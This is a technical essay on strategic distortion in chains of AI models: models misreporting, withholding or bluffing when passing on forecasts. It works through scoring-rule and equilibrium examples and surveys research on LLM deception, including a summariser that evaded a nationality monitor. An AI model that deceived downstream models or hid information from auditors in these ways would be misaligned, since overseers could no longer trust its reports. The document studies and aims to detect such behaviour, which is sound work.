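# Strategic distortion in chains of AI models that update a shared estimate

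## What a chain of models is, and what counts as strategic distortion

In a chain of models, each AI model receives a shared estimate, revises it using its own evidence and passes it to the next. The estimate can be a forecast, a plan or an assessment. A model can pass on a number alone, a number with a stated confidence, a written reason, or some mixture. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026), three commercial language models judged in turn whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote, and each passed its stance and reason to the next.

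Strategic distortion occurs when a model's report departs from its own belief because of the effect the report will have on models later in the chain. The idea comes from economics, where forecasters, advisers and traders usually know that somebody will act on what they say. Applying it to language models takes care because it is not obvious what a language model believes or what it could gain.

### Three models and a ship date

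Suppose a company wants the probability that a product will ship on time. Three models revise the estimate in turn. The first reads the supplier's emails, the second the test results, and the third the engineers' calendar. Each gets one private signal, evidence the other two never see, which is either favourable or unfavourable. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent of one another. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) illustrates its model with signals of the same kind.

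The probability before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The easiest way to get from one to the other is by odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule then reduces to a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the product ships on time divided by its probability if the product ships late. It is 0.70/0.30, or 7/3, for a favourable signal and 3/7 for an unfavourable one, so one of each leaves the estimate unchanged.

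A probability of 0.50 is odds of 1. If each favourable signal multiplies the odds by 2.33, the first raises the probability to 0.70, the second to 0.845 (odds of 5.44) and the third to 0.927 (odds of 12.7). Each reviser needs only the current estimate and the reliability of its own signal, not the history. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu state that this holds in general when the signals are independent given the outcome. It fails when they are not. For example, if the engineers' calendar looks good only because the engineers have seen the same test results, moving from 0.845 to 0.927 counts those results twice.

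Now suppose the second model reports 0.95 instead of its honest estimate of 0.845. The third model has an unfavourable signal and treats the reported figure as honest. It converts 0.95 to odds of 19, multiplies by 3/7, and ends at 0.89. It would have ended at 0.70 if the second model had reported honestly. The third model's arithmetic is correct, and an auditor who checked only its work could not tell where the extra 0.19 came from.

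A third model that had been told the set-up could detect that 0.95 was false, because two signals of this quality can never raise the estimate above 0.845. A more careful second model would lie only when its own signal was unfavourable, reporting 0.845 when its actual estimate was 0.50, which is identical to the hand-off it would honestly make after a favourable signal.

### Why a single forecaster should be honest

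The standard remedy for dishonest forecasts is to score them in a way that rewards honesty. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Brier proposed penalising the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the modern version is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

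Take a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports r. The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty. For the second model in the chain, reporting 0.95 while believing 0.845 raises the expected penalty from 0.131 to 0.142.

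The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and setting its slope to zero gives q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), so again r = q. The same exaggeration lowers the expected score from −0.432 to −0.508. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since the score falls without limit as the probability reported for the wrong outcome approaches 1.

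Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that on average no report does better than the forecaster's true belief. They are also strictly proper, because every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that some authors write such rules as penalties and others as payments, which changes only the sign. A rule can look plausible and still not be proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between r and y, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.51 would do best to report 1.

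The calculation assumes that the report affects nothing the forecaster cares about except the score. Part of this assumption is that the forecaster can't influence the event, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) trace to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. But a confident ship date, for instance, might lead a manager to move engineers elsewhere and so cause a delay. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove that the classical rules generally stop working once the forecast can influence what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem earlier in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

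In a chain, a model can also benefit from misreporting without affecting the product, because its report changes what later models report. Suppose the second model cares about its Brier score and also wants the final estimate to be high. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.845 worsens its expected score by 0.011 but raises the final estimate by about 0.10, averaged over the signals the third model might have. The model therefore gains from lying if it values a unit of final estimate at more than roughly a ninth of a unit of score. Smaller lies do even less damage to its score, because the expected loss shrinks with the square of the exaggeration. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, make the general point that a proper score ensures honesty when it is the agent's only payoff. Rewarding each model for its improvement on the estimate it received,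 as a market scoring rule does, creates other incentive problems.

### What happens when the reader knows

So far, the third model has accepted the estimate it receives too readily. Economists usually ask what happens when every agent in the chain understands the others' incentives. They study this using equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy and every agent interprets what it sees by Bayes' rule.

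Suppose the second model's only goal is a high final estimate and the third's is accuracy. Honest reporting by the second model and trust by the third is not an equilibrium, because the second could raise the estimate by lying. But suppose the second always reports as if the tests had gone well, and the third accounts for this. When the third model receives 0.845, it can infer that the supplier's emails were favourable but nothing about the tests, so it treats the number as 0.70. Neither model can now do better by changing its strategy alone. The third model is not deceived, but the estimate no longer reflects the test results, which the company paid for a model to read.

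Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after a message that no strategy would produce, such as the 0.95 above. The definition in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) therefore requires Bayesian updating only "wherever possible". It leaves open what a reader believes after such a message, and that belief can strongly affect whether a strategy is part of an equilibrium. Equilibrium is also a benchmark for ideal reasoners. A real model may lie when lying doesn't serve its objective, or accept a number despite strong reasons to doubt it.

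### Four ways to reach the same wrong number

Suppose two of the three signals are unfavourable and the evidence, combined honestly, supports an estimate of 0.30, but the chain ends at 0.70. At least four things could have caused this error.

| | What happened | Hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | The emails are favourable, the tests and calendar unfavourable. The second model believes 0.50 and reports 0.845 to push the final estimate up. | 0.70, 0.845, 0.70 |
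| Inherited error | The tests are favourable, the emails and calendar unfavourable. The first model misreads the emails, and every model reports what it believes. | 0.70, 0.845, 0.70 |
| Outside manipulation | The emails are favourable, the tests and calendar unfavourable. An outsider has planted reassuring text among the test results, and the second model takes it at face value. | 0.70, 0.845, 0.70 |
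| Herding | The emails are favourable, the tests and calendar unfavourable. The second and third models set their own signals aside and repeat the estimate they received. | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |

Three of the four sequences are identical. Herding produces the different one, but a second model that deliberately withheld its bad news would also pass on 0.70. If a model passes on only a number, withholding is hard to tell from lying. A written reason helps because it shows whether the model misstated the test results or left them out.

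The remedies differ. Changing the payoffs won't correct a misread email, so someone has to check the reading. Herding calls for collecting each model's estimate before showing it the earlier ones, and manipulation calls for controlling which models read untrusted text. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a single-model example of the problem, with a model generating the claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, it may be agreeing with a user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve. They argue that better training signals and calibration can help in the first two cases, but that the last requires constraining the model's objectives.

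A closer reading of the transcript may not settle the matter either. In one condition of the recall experiment, Hsu and colleagues showed ten real social-media comments to the first model only. Its stance moved towards the comments, yet only 4.9% of its written reasons restated a claim from them. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that even truthful planted posts can be enough to mislead agents, and that the resulting errors can survive a later review. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that a claim several agents repeat can pass for several independent pieces of evidence.

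The same error can also fall into different categories at different points in the chain. If the second model deliberately misreports its estimate and the third honestly updates on that report, the error is strategic distortion in the second model and inherited error in the third. A diagnosis therefore has to specify the model as well as the type of error.

### A three-part test

Evidence that a model is distorting strategically needs to show three things:

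1. The report differs from the model's belief, measured separately from the report.
2. The gap changes when the payoff changes.
3. The gain comes through the response of later models.

The first part rules out inherited error and most outside manipulation, because in those cases the model reports what it believes. Studies run it in several ways. Zhou and colleagues fix the evidence and the model's initial confidence, then ask for the confidence again under various payoffs. They include a neutral repeat to measure how much answers shift just from asking twice. Arghal and colleagues tell the model its true chance of success, so that a false report can't be an honest misjudgement. On real tasks, they first ask for its confidence outside the game. Hsu and colleagues record the stance each model takes from the evidence alone, before it reads any predecessor's output.

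Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, applied the same idea to single models on a large scale. They compared a model's answer to a neutral question, taken as its belief, with its statement under pressure to say something false. They count a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie, and a false belief as an inaccuracy. Among ten models they list from early 2025, the share of lies ran from 26.6% to 63.0%. Like most benchmarks, MASK leaves out lies of omission. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested fabrication but only 18% tested omission. This is a serious gap for chains, where withholding information may be the easiest form of distortion.

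The second part of the definition is needed because a model may overstate its confidence everywhere out of habit, so a gap between belief and report isn't enough to show strategy. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains this with a trading agent that has or hasn't used inside information. Denying an insider trade that took place protects the profits, while confessing to one that never took place is just as false but protects nothing. If the model favours both falsehoods equally, it has a problem with accuracy. If it favours the profitable one, the payoff is plausibly part of the reason.

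The third part is the hardest to establish and also the easiest to skip. A model that a grader rewards directly for sounding confident would meet the first two parts without trying to influence any later model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude, with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have no view about its owner's beliefs and may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. In a chain, a similar test would tell the second model that the third will not see its number, or will discount it, and check whether the exaggeration goes away. If the model still reports 0.95, the exaggeration is a learned habit like the dog's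 whining, rather than an attempt to change the third model's estimate.

### What "belief" and "gain" can mean for a language model

Philosophers have not settled whether language models have degrees of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible but unproven that they do. They add that even if such states exist, the usual ways of measuring them may not track the truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and acknowledges that perhaps no representation in these models meets them.

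Experimenters use less demanding definitions of belief. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie, so a model whose answers vary has no belief on the matter. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They had models state the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, choose an action for the same patient. If the action still helps to predict the true diagnosis once the stated probability is known, the model had information that its stated probability left out. They found that this does happen, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which is fairly encouraging for measuring beliefs by asking.

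Asking a model what it believes can still mislead. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest report of a new belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) points out that a separate question may also bring out information the model never used in its original decision. The wording of the question matters too. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), models expressed more confidence in defending an answer than in its being true. When an experimenter supplies the signals, as in the ship-date example, Bayes' rule gives the belief a model should have, but a model that departs from it through an arithmetic error is not distorting strategically.

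"Gain" is also hard to define. Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to justify assuming particular preferences for a language model, and hard to pay one credibly in a simulation. In practice the word covers several things, including a payoff stated in an experiment, as in Zhou and colleagues, and an objective set in a prompt. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) instructs some trading models to maximise their payoff over the current and all future rounds, and others to be short-sighted. Shkolnikov objects that an objective does not become the model's own just because a prompt supplies it, and Smith and colleagues add that the model may only be playing a part. Both are fair objections to the claim that models are deceitful by nature, but they matter less to a company whose own prompt tells the second model to keep the launch on track, because the company has supplied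 the motive.

The remaining candidate is the reward a model received in training, which may not appear in any prompt. Smith and colleagues discuss a system, from earlier work by other researchers, in which one copy of a model summarises loan applications and another copy decides on them. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The summariser began describing disfavoured applicants more critically, and the decider acted on those descriptions. This is a two-model chain in which the upstream model is rewarded for how the downstream model responds to its report. Smith and colleagues decline to call the summariser's behaviour strategic without further investigation, because training may have produced only a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities.

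## Theory: when each model is paid for improving the estimate

When each model in a chain is scored on its own forecast, it can get credit for improvements made by earlier models. If the first two models have moved the ship-date estimate from 0.50 to 0.845, a third model with no evidence can repeat 0.845 and get the same score as the second. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids this by giving each model the score of its new estimate minus the score of the estimate it replaced, so repeating the previous estimate earns nothing.

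Hanson's rule is best known from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a product launch. It needs only a sequence of revisers and an outcome that somebody eventually observes, so workflows without such an outcome need a different reward rule. An agent that revises once does best by being honest, but one that gets a second turn may do better by keeping quiet or lying at first, depending on how its evidence relates to everyone else's.

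### The payment and what it costs

Suppose a reviser changes the probability of an event from r to x. Under the logarithmic version of the rule it receives

b log(x/r) if the event happens, and b log((1 − x)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't.

The constant b scales the payments. With b = 1 and base-2 logarithms, payments are in bits, and a reviser earns one bit for correctly moving a probability from 0.50 to 1.

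In the ship-date chain with three favourable signals, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.845 and 0.927. If the product ships on time, the three models earn 0.49, 0.27 and 0.13 bits. If it ships late, they lose 0.74, 0.95 and 1.09 bits. The third model moves the estimate least but loses most if the product is late, because it cuts the probability of a late product by more than half, from 0.155 to 0.073.

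A reviser that believes the probability is q, and reports q, expects to earn

D(q‖r) = q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This is the relative entropy of q with respect to r, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when q equals r and positive otherwise, so a reviser expects a profit exactly when its evidence has moved its estimate away from the number it received. The second model in the example expects a profit of 0.082 bits.

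The sponsor's total payment does not grow with the length of the chain. Each model is paid the score of its new estimate minus the score of the estimate it replaced, so the intermediate scores cancel and the total depends only on the first and last estimates. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) shows that under the logarithmic rule the sponsor can lose at most b log n if the chain starts by treating n outcomes as equally likely. For a yes-or-no event, that is b bits. In the ship-date example, the sponsor pays 0.89 bits if the product is on time and collects 2.78 bits if it is late.

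### An agent that revises once

If a reviser believes q but reports x, its expected payment is

D(q‖r) − D(q‖x).

The model inherits r, so it can't change the first term. The second term is zero when x equals q and positive for every other report, so honest reporting is best. In the earlier example, the second model has an expected gain of 0.082 bits if it honestly reports 0.845, but an expected loss of 0.029 bits if it exaggerates to 0.95.

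The proof does not require r to be honest. If an earlier model lied, a later model that recognizes the lie profits from correcting it. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls honesty strictly dominant when every agent has only one turn, meaning that honesty beats any alternative whatever the others do.

As with a single forecaster's score, the proof assumes that the agent cares only about its payment. It also applies only to this kind of payment. In a dynamic parimutuel market, those who backed the right outcome split a common pool. Chen, Reeves and colleagues found in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that in such a market, even with only two agents and two stages, an agent that expects a much better-informed successor may move the estimate only partway to its belief, or leave it unchanged.

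### When the first agent gets a second turn

Now suppose one agent, Alice, gets a second turn. She revises the estimate, Bob revises it, Alice revises it again, and then everyone learns the outcome. Bob has only one turn, so he reports what he believes. Alice does the same on her last turn. It remains to work out what she should report on her first.

Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin and see only their own result. The shared estimate is the probability that both coins came up heads, and it starts at 0.25.

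If Alice is honest, she moves the estimate to 0.50 with heads and to 0 with tails. With heads, she earns 1 bit if Bob also has heads and loses 0.585 if he doesn't, for an average of 0.208. With tails, she always earns 0.415. Her average over both cases is 0.311 bits. Bob then combines her report with his own coin to get the right answer, so she can earn nothing on her second turn.

If Alice instead leaves the estimate at 0.25, and Bob knows that this is her policy, he moves it to 0.50 with heads and to 0 with tails. When he reports 0.50, Alice knows the answer, so she moves the estimate to 1 or 0 and earns 1 bit either way. Bob has heads half the time, so waiting earns her 0.50 bits on average, whichever coin she holds.

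The two agents earn a total of 0.811 bits in both cases because the final estimate is right in both. Waiting shifts 0.189 bits of that total from Bob to Alice. The company that ordered the forecast may hardly notice unless it reads the estimate before Alice's second turn or the chain stops early. In either case, it would see an estimate of 0.50, when honest agents would already have reached 1 or 0.

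Alice can do even better if Bob takes her first report at face value. Suppose she has tails but reports 0.50, as if she had heads, which loses her 0.585 bits. If Bob has heads, he concludes that both coins are heads and moves the estimate to 1. Alice knows that the event is impossible and moves it to 0. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob's loss for being certain and wrong is unlimited, and so is Alice's gain for correcting him. It therefore can't be an equilibrium for Alice to report honestly and Bob to trust her.

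An equilibrium needs a suspicious Bob. Chen and colleagues work one out for a simplified game in which Alice must either report honestly or act as if she had heads. Their formula, applied to fair coins, has Alice pretend one time in three when she holds tails. A report of 0.50 then comes from a real heads three times out of four, so a Bob with heads moves the estimate to 0.75 rather than 1. This is just enough suspicion to make Alice indifferent when she holds tails:

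- Honesty earns her 0.415 bits.
- Bluffing loses 0.585 at once and gains 2 bits, from moving 0.75 to 0, in the half of cases where Bob has heads. That also comes to 0.415.

She averages 0.415 bits in this equilibrium, more than the 0.311 she would get from honesty with a trusting Bob but less than the 0.50 she would get from waiting, which the simplified game does not allow. Suppose she could wait, and Bob treated an unexpected report of 0.50 with the same suspicion as before. Reporting 0.50 would still earn her 0.415 bits with either coin, so she would prefer to wait. She would also prefer waiting to reporting any other number, given suitable beliefs on Bob's part. Waiting would then be an equilibrium, so the bluffing in this example depends on the rule against waiting.

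### Two noisy readings of one fact

The ship-date signals give the opposite result. Let Alice and Bob each have one of them, and let the estimate start at 0.50.

If Alice reports honestly at once, she expects to earn 0.119 bits. If she waits, Bob earns the 0.119 and she gets 0.100 for adding her signal to his. A third agent would get 0.086. Each new signal improves the estimate less than the last because it partly repeats what the estimate already contains.

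| Expected payment in bits | Two coins, event "both heads" | Two 70% signals of one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, if she reports honestly at once | 0.311 | 0.119 |
| Alice, if she waits for Bob | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Alice and Bob together | 0.811 | 0.219 |

Bluffing doesn't help Alice either, even if Bob believes everything she reports. Suppose she has a favourable signal and reports 0.30 instead of 0.70. This lowers her first-round score by 0.489 bits compared with honesty. Bob, misled, moves the estimate to 0.50 when the evidence supports 0.845, or to 0.155 when it supports 0.50. Alice gains 0.414 bits on average by correcting him, so she ends up 0.075 bits worse off overall.

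### What separates the two cases

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that under the logarithmic rule, an agent that honestly reveals a signal expects to earn the conditional mutual information between the signal and the outcome. This is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome, given what the earlier reports revealed.

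Write A and B for the two signals, W for the outcome and I for mutual information. Alice earns I(A;W) if she speaks first and I(A;W|B) if she waits, where the bar means "once B is known". The difference between them is

I(A;W) − I(A;W|B) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|W).

The right-hand side compares how much the two signals reveal about each other before and after the outcome is known. Each ship-date signal is informative about the other only because both reflect the same fact, so once that fact is known, the last term is zero, and speaking first is better by 0.019 bits. The coins are independent at the start, so I(A;B) is zero. But someone who learns that the event failed and that Alice has heads can infer that Bob has tails. The last term is then 0.189 bits, which is exactly what Alice gains by waiting.

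Kong and Schoenebeck extend the argument to the case where Alice reveals part of her signal now and the rest later, but they assume that agents can only hide evidence, not misrepresent it. Chen and colleagues also allow lying. Their agents maximise expected payment, know the joint distribution of all the signals and the outcome, and reason by Bayes' rule. Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove the following for the logarithmic rule.

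When signals are independent given the outcome, honest reporting by every agent on its first turn is an equilibrium for any finite number of agents and turns. It is the only equilibrium if every signal is also informative and an agent's different possible signals lead it to different posteriors. The proof relies on the total payment being fixed, so Alice gains whatever Bob loses. Bob earns least when the estimate he receives already includes all the information he could get from Alice's signal, and only honest reporting guarantees this.

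When signals are unconditionally independent, honest reporting is not an equilibrium if some agent gets another turn after others have moved. Chen and colleagues prove this for cases where each agent's signal always matters, whatever signals the others hold. The two-coin example does not meet this condition, because Alice's coin is irrelevant if Bob has tails, but the calculation above shows that honest reporting is not an equilibrium there either.

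With outright independent signals, chains with no fixed last turn are worse still, because no equilibrium reveals all the evidence after a finite number of revisions. If one did, the second-to-last agent would gain more by bluffing and then revising the estimate again after the last agent. When signals are independent given the outcome, honesty remains an equilibrium, and it is the only one that reveals all the evidence in finite time.

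These two kinds of independence can't both hold unless the signals are uninformative. Signals can also have neither kind, depending on each other both before and after the outcome is known, but Chen and colleagues leave that case aside.

### Paying less for later revisions

Agents distort their reports to profit from a second turn, so Chen and colleagues propose making later turns less profitable. The sponsor discounts payments by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, and the discount grows with each round. An agent with one turn still does best to be honest, because scaling its payment doesn't change which report is best. Honesty also remains the only equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome.

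For signals that are independent outright, the discount forces the estimate towards the right answer. The argument is easiest to follow with the two coins, in a chain where Alice and Bob alternate indefinitely and δ cuts payments by half after each pair of turns. At the start, the estimate is missing 0.811 bits of information. Alice can always secure 0.311 by being honest on her first turn, and Bob can secure at least as much on his. Together they must therefore expect at least 0.623 bits in equilibrium. If D bits are still missing after their first two turns, those turns have paid 0.811 − D and all the later ones can pay at most D/2. So

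0.811 − D + D/2 ≥ 0.623,

which means that D is at most about 0.38. Repeating the argument on the rest of the game shows that the missing information shrinks exponentially with the number of revisions. How fast it shrinks depends on δ and on how strongly the signals need each other. The theorem leaves out the extreme case in which neither signal is worth anything alone.

Convergence is a weaker guarantee than honesty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents may still bluff some of the time in the discounted market. In the coin example, an Alice with tails who fools a trusting Bob can still collect an unlimited payment, and halving that payment doesn't deter her because it remains unlimited. The theory also assumes that every agent has all its evidence from the start. If evidence arrives over time, discounting underpays a model that honestly reports what it learned late.

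### Substitutes and complements

Independence is a convenient but narrow condition. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, replaced it with a condition on the signals' value. A signal's value is how much knowing it raises an agent's expected score. Two signals are informational substitutes if each is less valuable once the other is known, and complements if each is more valuable. Alice can reveal part of what she knows, or a deliberately blurred version of it, so their theorems use a strong form of the definition, in which the comparison must also hold for partial and blurred signals.

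The results apply to any strictly proper scoring rule. If the signals are strict substitutes, then in every equilibrium each agent reveals all it knows before the next agent's first turn. If they are strict complements, then in every equilibrium the agents delay as long as possible, and each reveals nothing until the agent that finishes before it has taken its last turn. Conversely, if the signals are not strong substitutes, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium for some order of turns.

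These theorems also require that different sets of signals never lead to the same posterior. The ship-date signals don't meet this requirement, because good emails with bad tests and bad emails with good tests both give 0.50. The 2010 results still cover the ship-date signals.

Under this definition, the scoring rule itself helps to determine whether two signals are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner show that signals independent given the outcome are always substitutes under the logarithmic rule but not always under the quadratic rule, which is Brier's rule in another form. They point to an event with a prior probability of 0.90 and two signals that are each right 80% of the time. Working out the payments gives:

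| | First to report | Second to report |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule (bits) | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Brier's rule (reduction in expected penalty) | 0.015 | 0.019 |

One unfavourable signal lowers the probability only to 0.69, while two lower it to 0.36. The Brier rule gives more weight to the change that the two signals produce together, so an agent would rather report second. A developer who chose the Brier rule over the logarithmic rule because it penalizes false certainty less harshly would in this case also give models a reason to hold back information.

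Chen and Waggoner prove that no scoring rule turns every set of signals into substitutes. If the event is that exactly one of two fair coins came up heads, for example, the signals are never substitutes in any meaningful sense, whatever the scoring rule. In less extreme cases, the designer can make early reports more attractive by choosing a rule that rewards the first moves away from the prior more than moves further out.

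### Alice's first report as persuasion

Many signals are neither pure substitutes nor pure complements. Kong and Schoenebeck note that even a single bit can behave as both, so that its owner wants to release part of it immediately and part at the end. To study such cases, Anunrojwong and colleagues use a version of the game in which Alice must announce in advance how she will turn her signal into a message. She is then first paid for the estimate that an outsider would form from the message. Since the total payment is fixed, her best policy is the one that leaves Bob the least to earn.

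In the two-coin example, if she always reveals her coin, Bob is left with 0.500 bits. If she sends "heads" whenever she has heads and one time in three when she has tails, he is left with 0.366 bits. Her best policy is to send "heads" every time, which leaves him with 0.311 bits. Bob expects her to do this, so the message carries no information and is equivalent to silence.

Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that little changes when Alice no longer has to stick to an announced policy. For scoring rules with a smooth expected score, and for any margin ε however small, the ordinary game has an approximate equilibrium in which Alice plays within ε of her best announced policy. Suppose Bob expected some other policy and Alice quietly switched to her best one. Bob would earn least under that policy even if he knew about it. Because he doesn't know, he updates on a wrong assumption and earns even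 less, and the amount he loses goes to Alice.

This makes her first turn a problem of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for disclosing evidence in order to influence a receiver's decision, and the receiver knows the rule. In the formal proof, the receiver is an imaginary decision maker, not Bob, and this decision maker's payoffs reproduce the scoring rule. Alice wants Bob's signal to add as little as possible to the value this decision maker gets from her message. Finding her best policy can be hard, but Anunrojwong and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several cases, mostly ones where an agent has only a few possible signals.

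An auditor who checks only Alice's calibration, that is, whether events happen as often as she predicts, would not detect that she knew more than she reported. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that in equilibrium Alice can always be taken to report the correct probability given her blurred message. Under the one-in-three policy, for example, she would report 0.375 when her message is "heads", and the event would happen in 37.5% of those cases. To detect what she withheld, the auditor needs the separate measurement of belief that the three-part test calls for.

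### Honest agents who agree too soon

A chain can also fail to combine its evidence when everyone reports honestly. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin and estimate the probability that the results differ. Alice's own result leaves that probability at 0.50, so she reports 0.50, and Bob does the same. They can keep reporting 0.50 forever, although their two coins together determine the answer.

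Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. It isn't one of the four causes of error described earlier, because both agents use their own evidence, report what they believe and make no mistake. The problem is that the number they exchange can't convey their evidence. The payment doesn't help, since neither coin improves the estimate by itself and so neither earns anything. Sharing the evidence does help. If Bob tells Alice how his coin landed as well as giving her his 0.50, she can move the estimate to 0 or 1.

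Agreement is much better evidence when the signals are independent given the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if each agent's remaining private evidence would add at most ε bits by itself, then the remaining evidence of all n agents together would add at most nε bits. With five models and ε of 0.01, the estimate is missing at most 0.05 bits. The bound holds even if the agents exchange only rough summaries, such as "high", "medium" and "low", and some have withheld evidence.

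### Which case do model pipelines resemble?

The theorems leave open which structure a particular AI workflow has, so the following is inference from how such workflows divide up their evidence.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, customers each see whether their own copy of a product breaks in its first month, which gives them a noisy reading of a fact that is already fixed, the quality of the materials. In another, voters each know their own vote, and the votes together produce the result. A pipeline in which several models check the same claim against different documents, or review the same code for a bug, resembles the customer example. The models' signals should be roughly independent given the truth, so the theory predicts early and honest reports. A pipeline that splits a plan into parts, each of which has to work for the plan to succeed, is more like the voters or the two coins,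 and the theory predicts delay.

The emails, tests and calendar in the ship-date chain could be substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if they all reflect how well the project is going. They are complements if the product needs the parts to arrive, the tests to pass and the engineers to be free, and these three conditions are unrelated. The company's three models and their prompts might be identical in both cases.

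Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their signals remain correlated even when the truth is known. In the extreme case, two copies read the same document and draw the same conclusion. Their signals are then substitutes under any scoring rule, because the second reading adds nothing. If the signals overlap only partially, they could be either substitutes or complements.

The number of turns matters at least as much as the evidence. In a straight chain where each model takes one turn and is rewarded separately, each does best by reporting honestly, with either kind of signal. The danger arises in loops. A planning model that drafts an estimate, receives criticism and then revises it is in Alice's position. So are two different models that take the first and third turns, if training rewards them for their combined reward. The most exposed design is therefore a loop in which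 each model holds a different part of the relevant information. Splitting a large task among specialists who report back to a planner can easily produce such a loop.

Even there, the equilibrium results describe agents who know the joint distribution of everyone's evidence and can work out how the others will respond. A language model that can do neither might misjudge whether bluffing would increase its reward, and so bluff too little or too much. We therefore need experiments with language models trading under this rule.

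## Theory: when a model cares what is finally decided

A market scoring rule pays a model for its own revision. In many workflows, a model's objective depends instead on what the last model decides. A prompt may tell one model to protect a budget, or training may have rewarded it when the last model approved its plan. (Having one's own answer selected over others is a separate motive.)

When a model cares about the final decision, how much information it passes on depends on the messages it can send. It may be free to claim anything, able to withhold evidence but not fake it, or required to follow a disclosure rule fixed in advance. Economists have worked out all three cases for chains.

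Suppose the last model in a chain decides what share of a computing budget a project gets. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the first model observes it. The last model aims to choose a share a that minimizes (a − θ)² on average, so it chooses its average estimate of θ. A model with bias b aims to minimize (a − θ − b)² instead. With b = +0.1, its preferred outcome gives the project a tenth of the budget more than it needs.

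### Why an unsupported claim becomes vague

Suppose the first model has a bias of +0.1 and reports directly to the last. Nobody can check the report, and the first model loses nothing by sending a false one. Economists call this cheap talk. If the last model accepted the number as reported, the first would add 0.1. If the last model subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the first would add 0.2, and so on, so the last model can't rely on precise reports.

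Vaguer ones can. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. Take the simplest case, where the first model says "low" if θ is below a cutoff x and "high" if it is above. The last model responds with the middle of the interval, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At the cutoff, the first model has to be indifferent between the two messages, so the share it wants, x + b, must lie halfway between the two responses:

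x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the last model chooses 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is 0.25, the first model's ideal outcome is 0.35, and it would claim 0.35 to a reader that believed it. But of the two values the last model can choose, 0.15 is closer to 0.35, so the first model reports "low".

The cutoff reaches zero when b is 0.25, and beyond that the first model can convey nothing. The first model can report more finely only if its bias is smaller. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides, shows that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals fit only if b is below 1/12.

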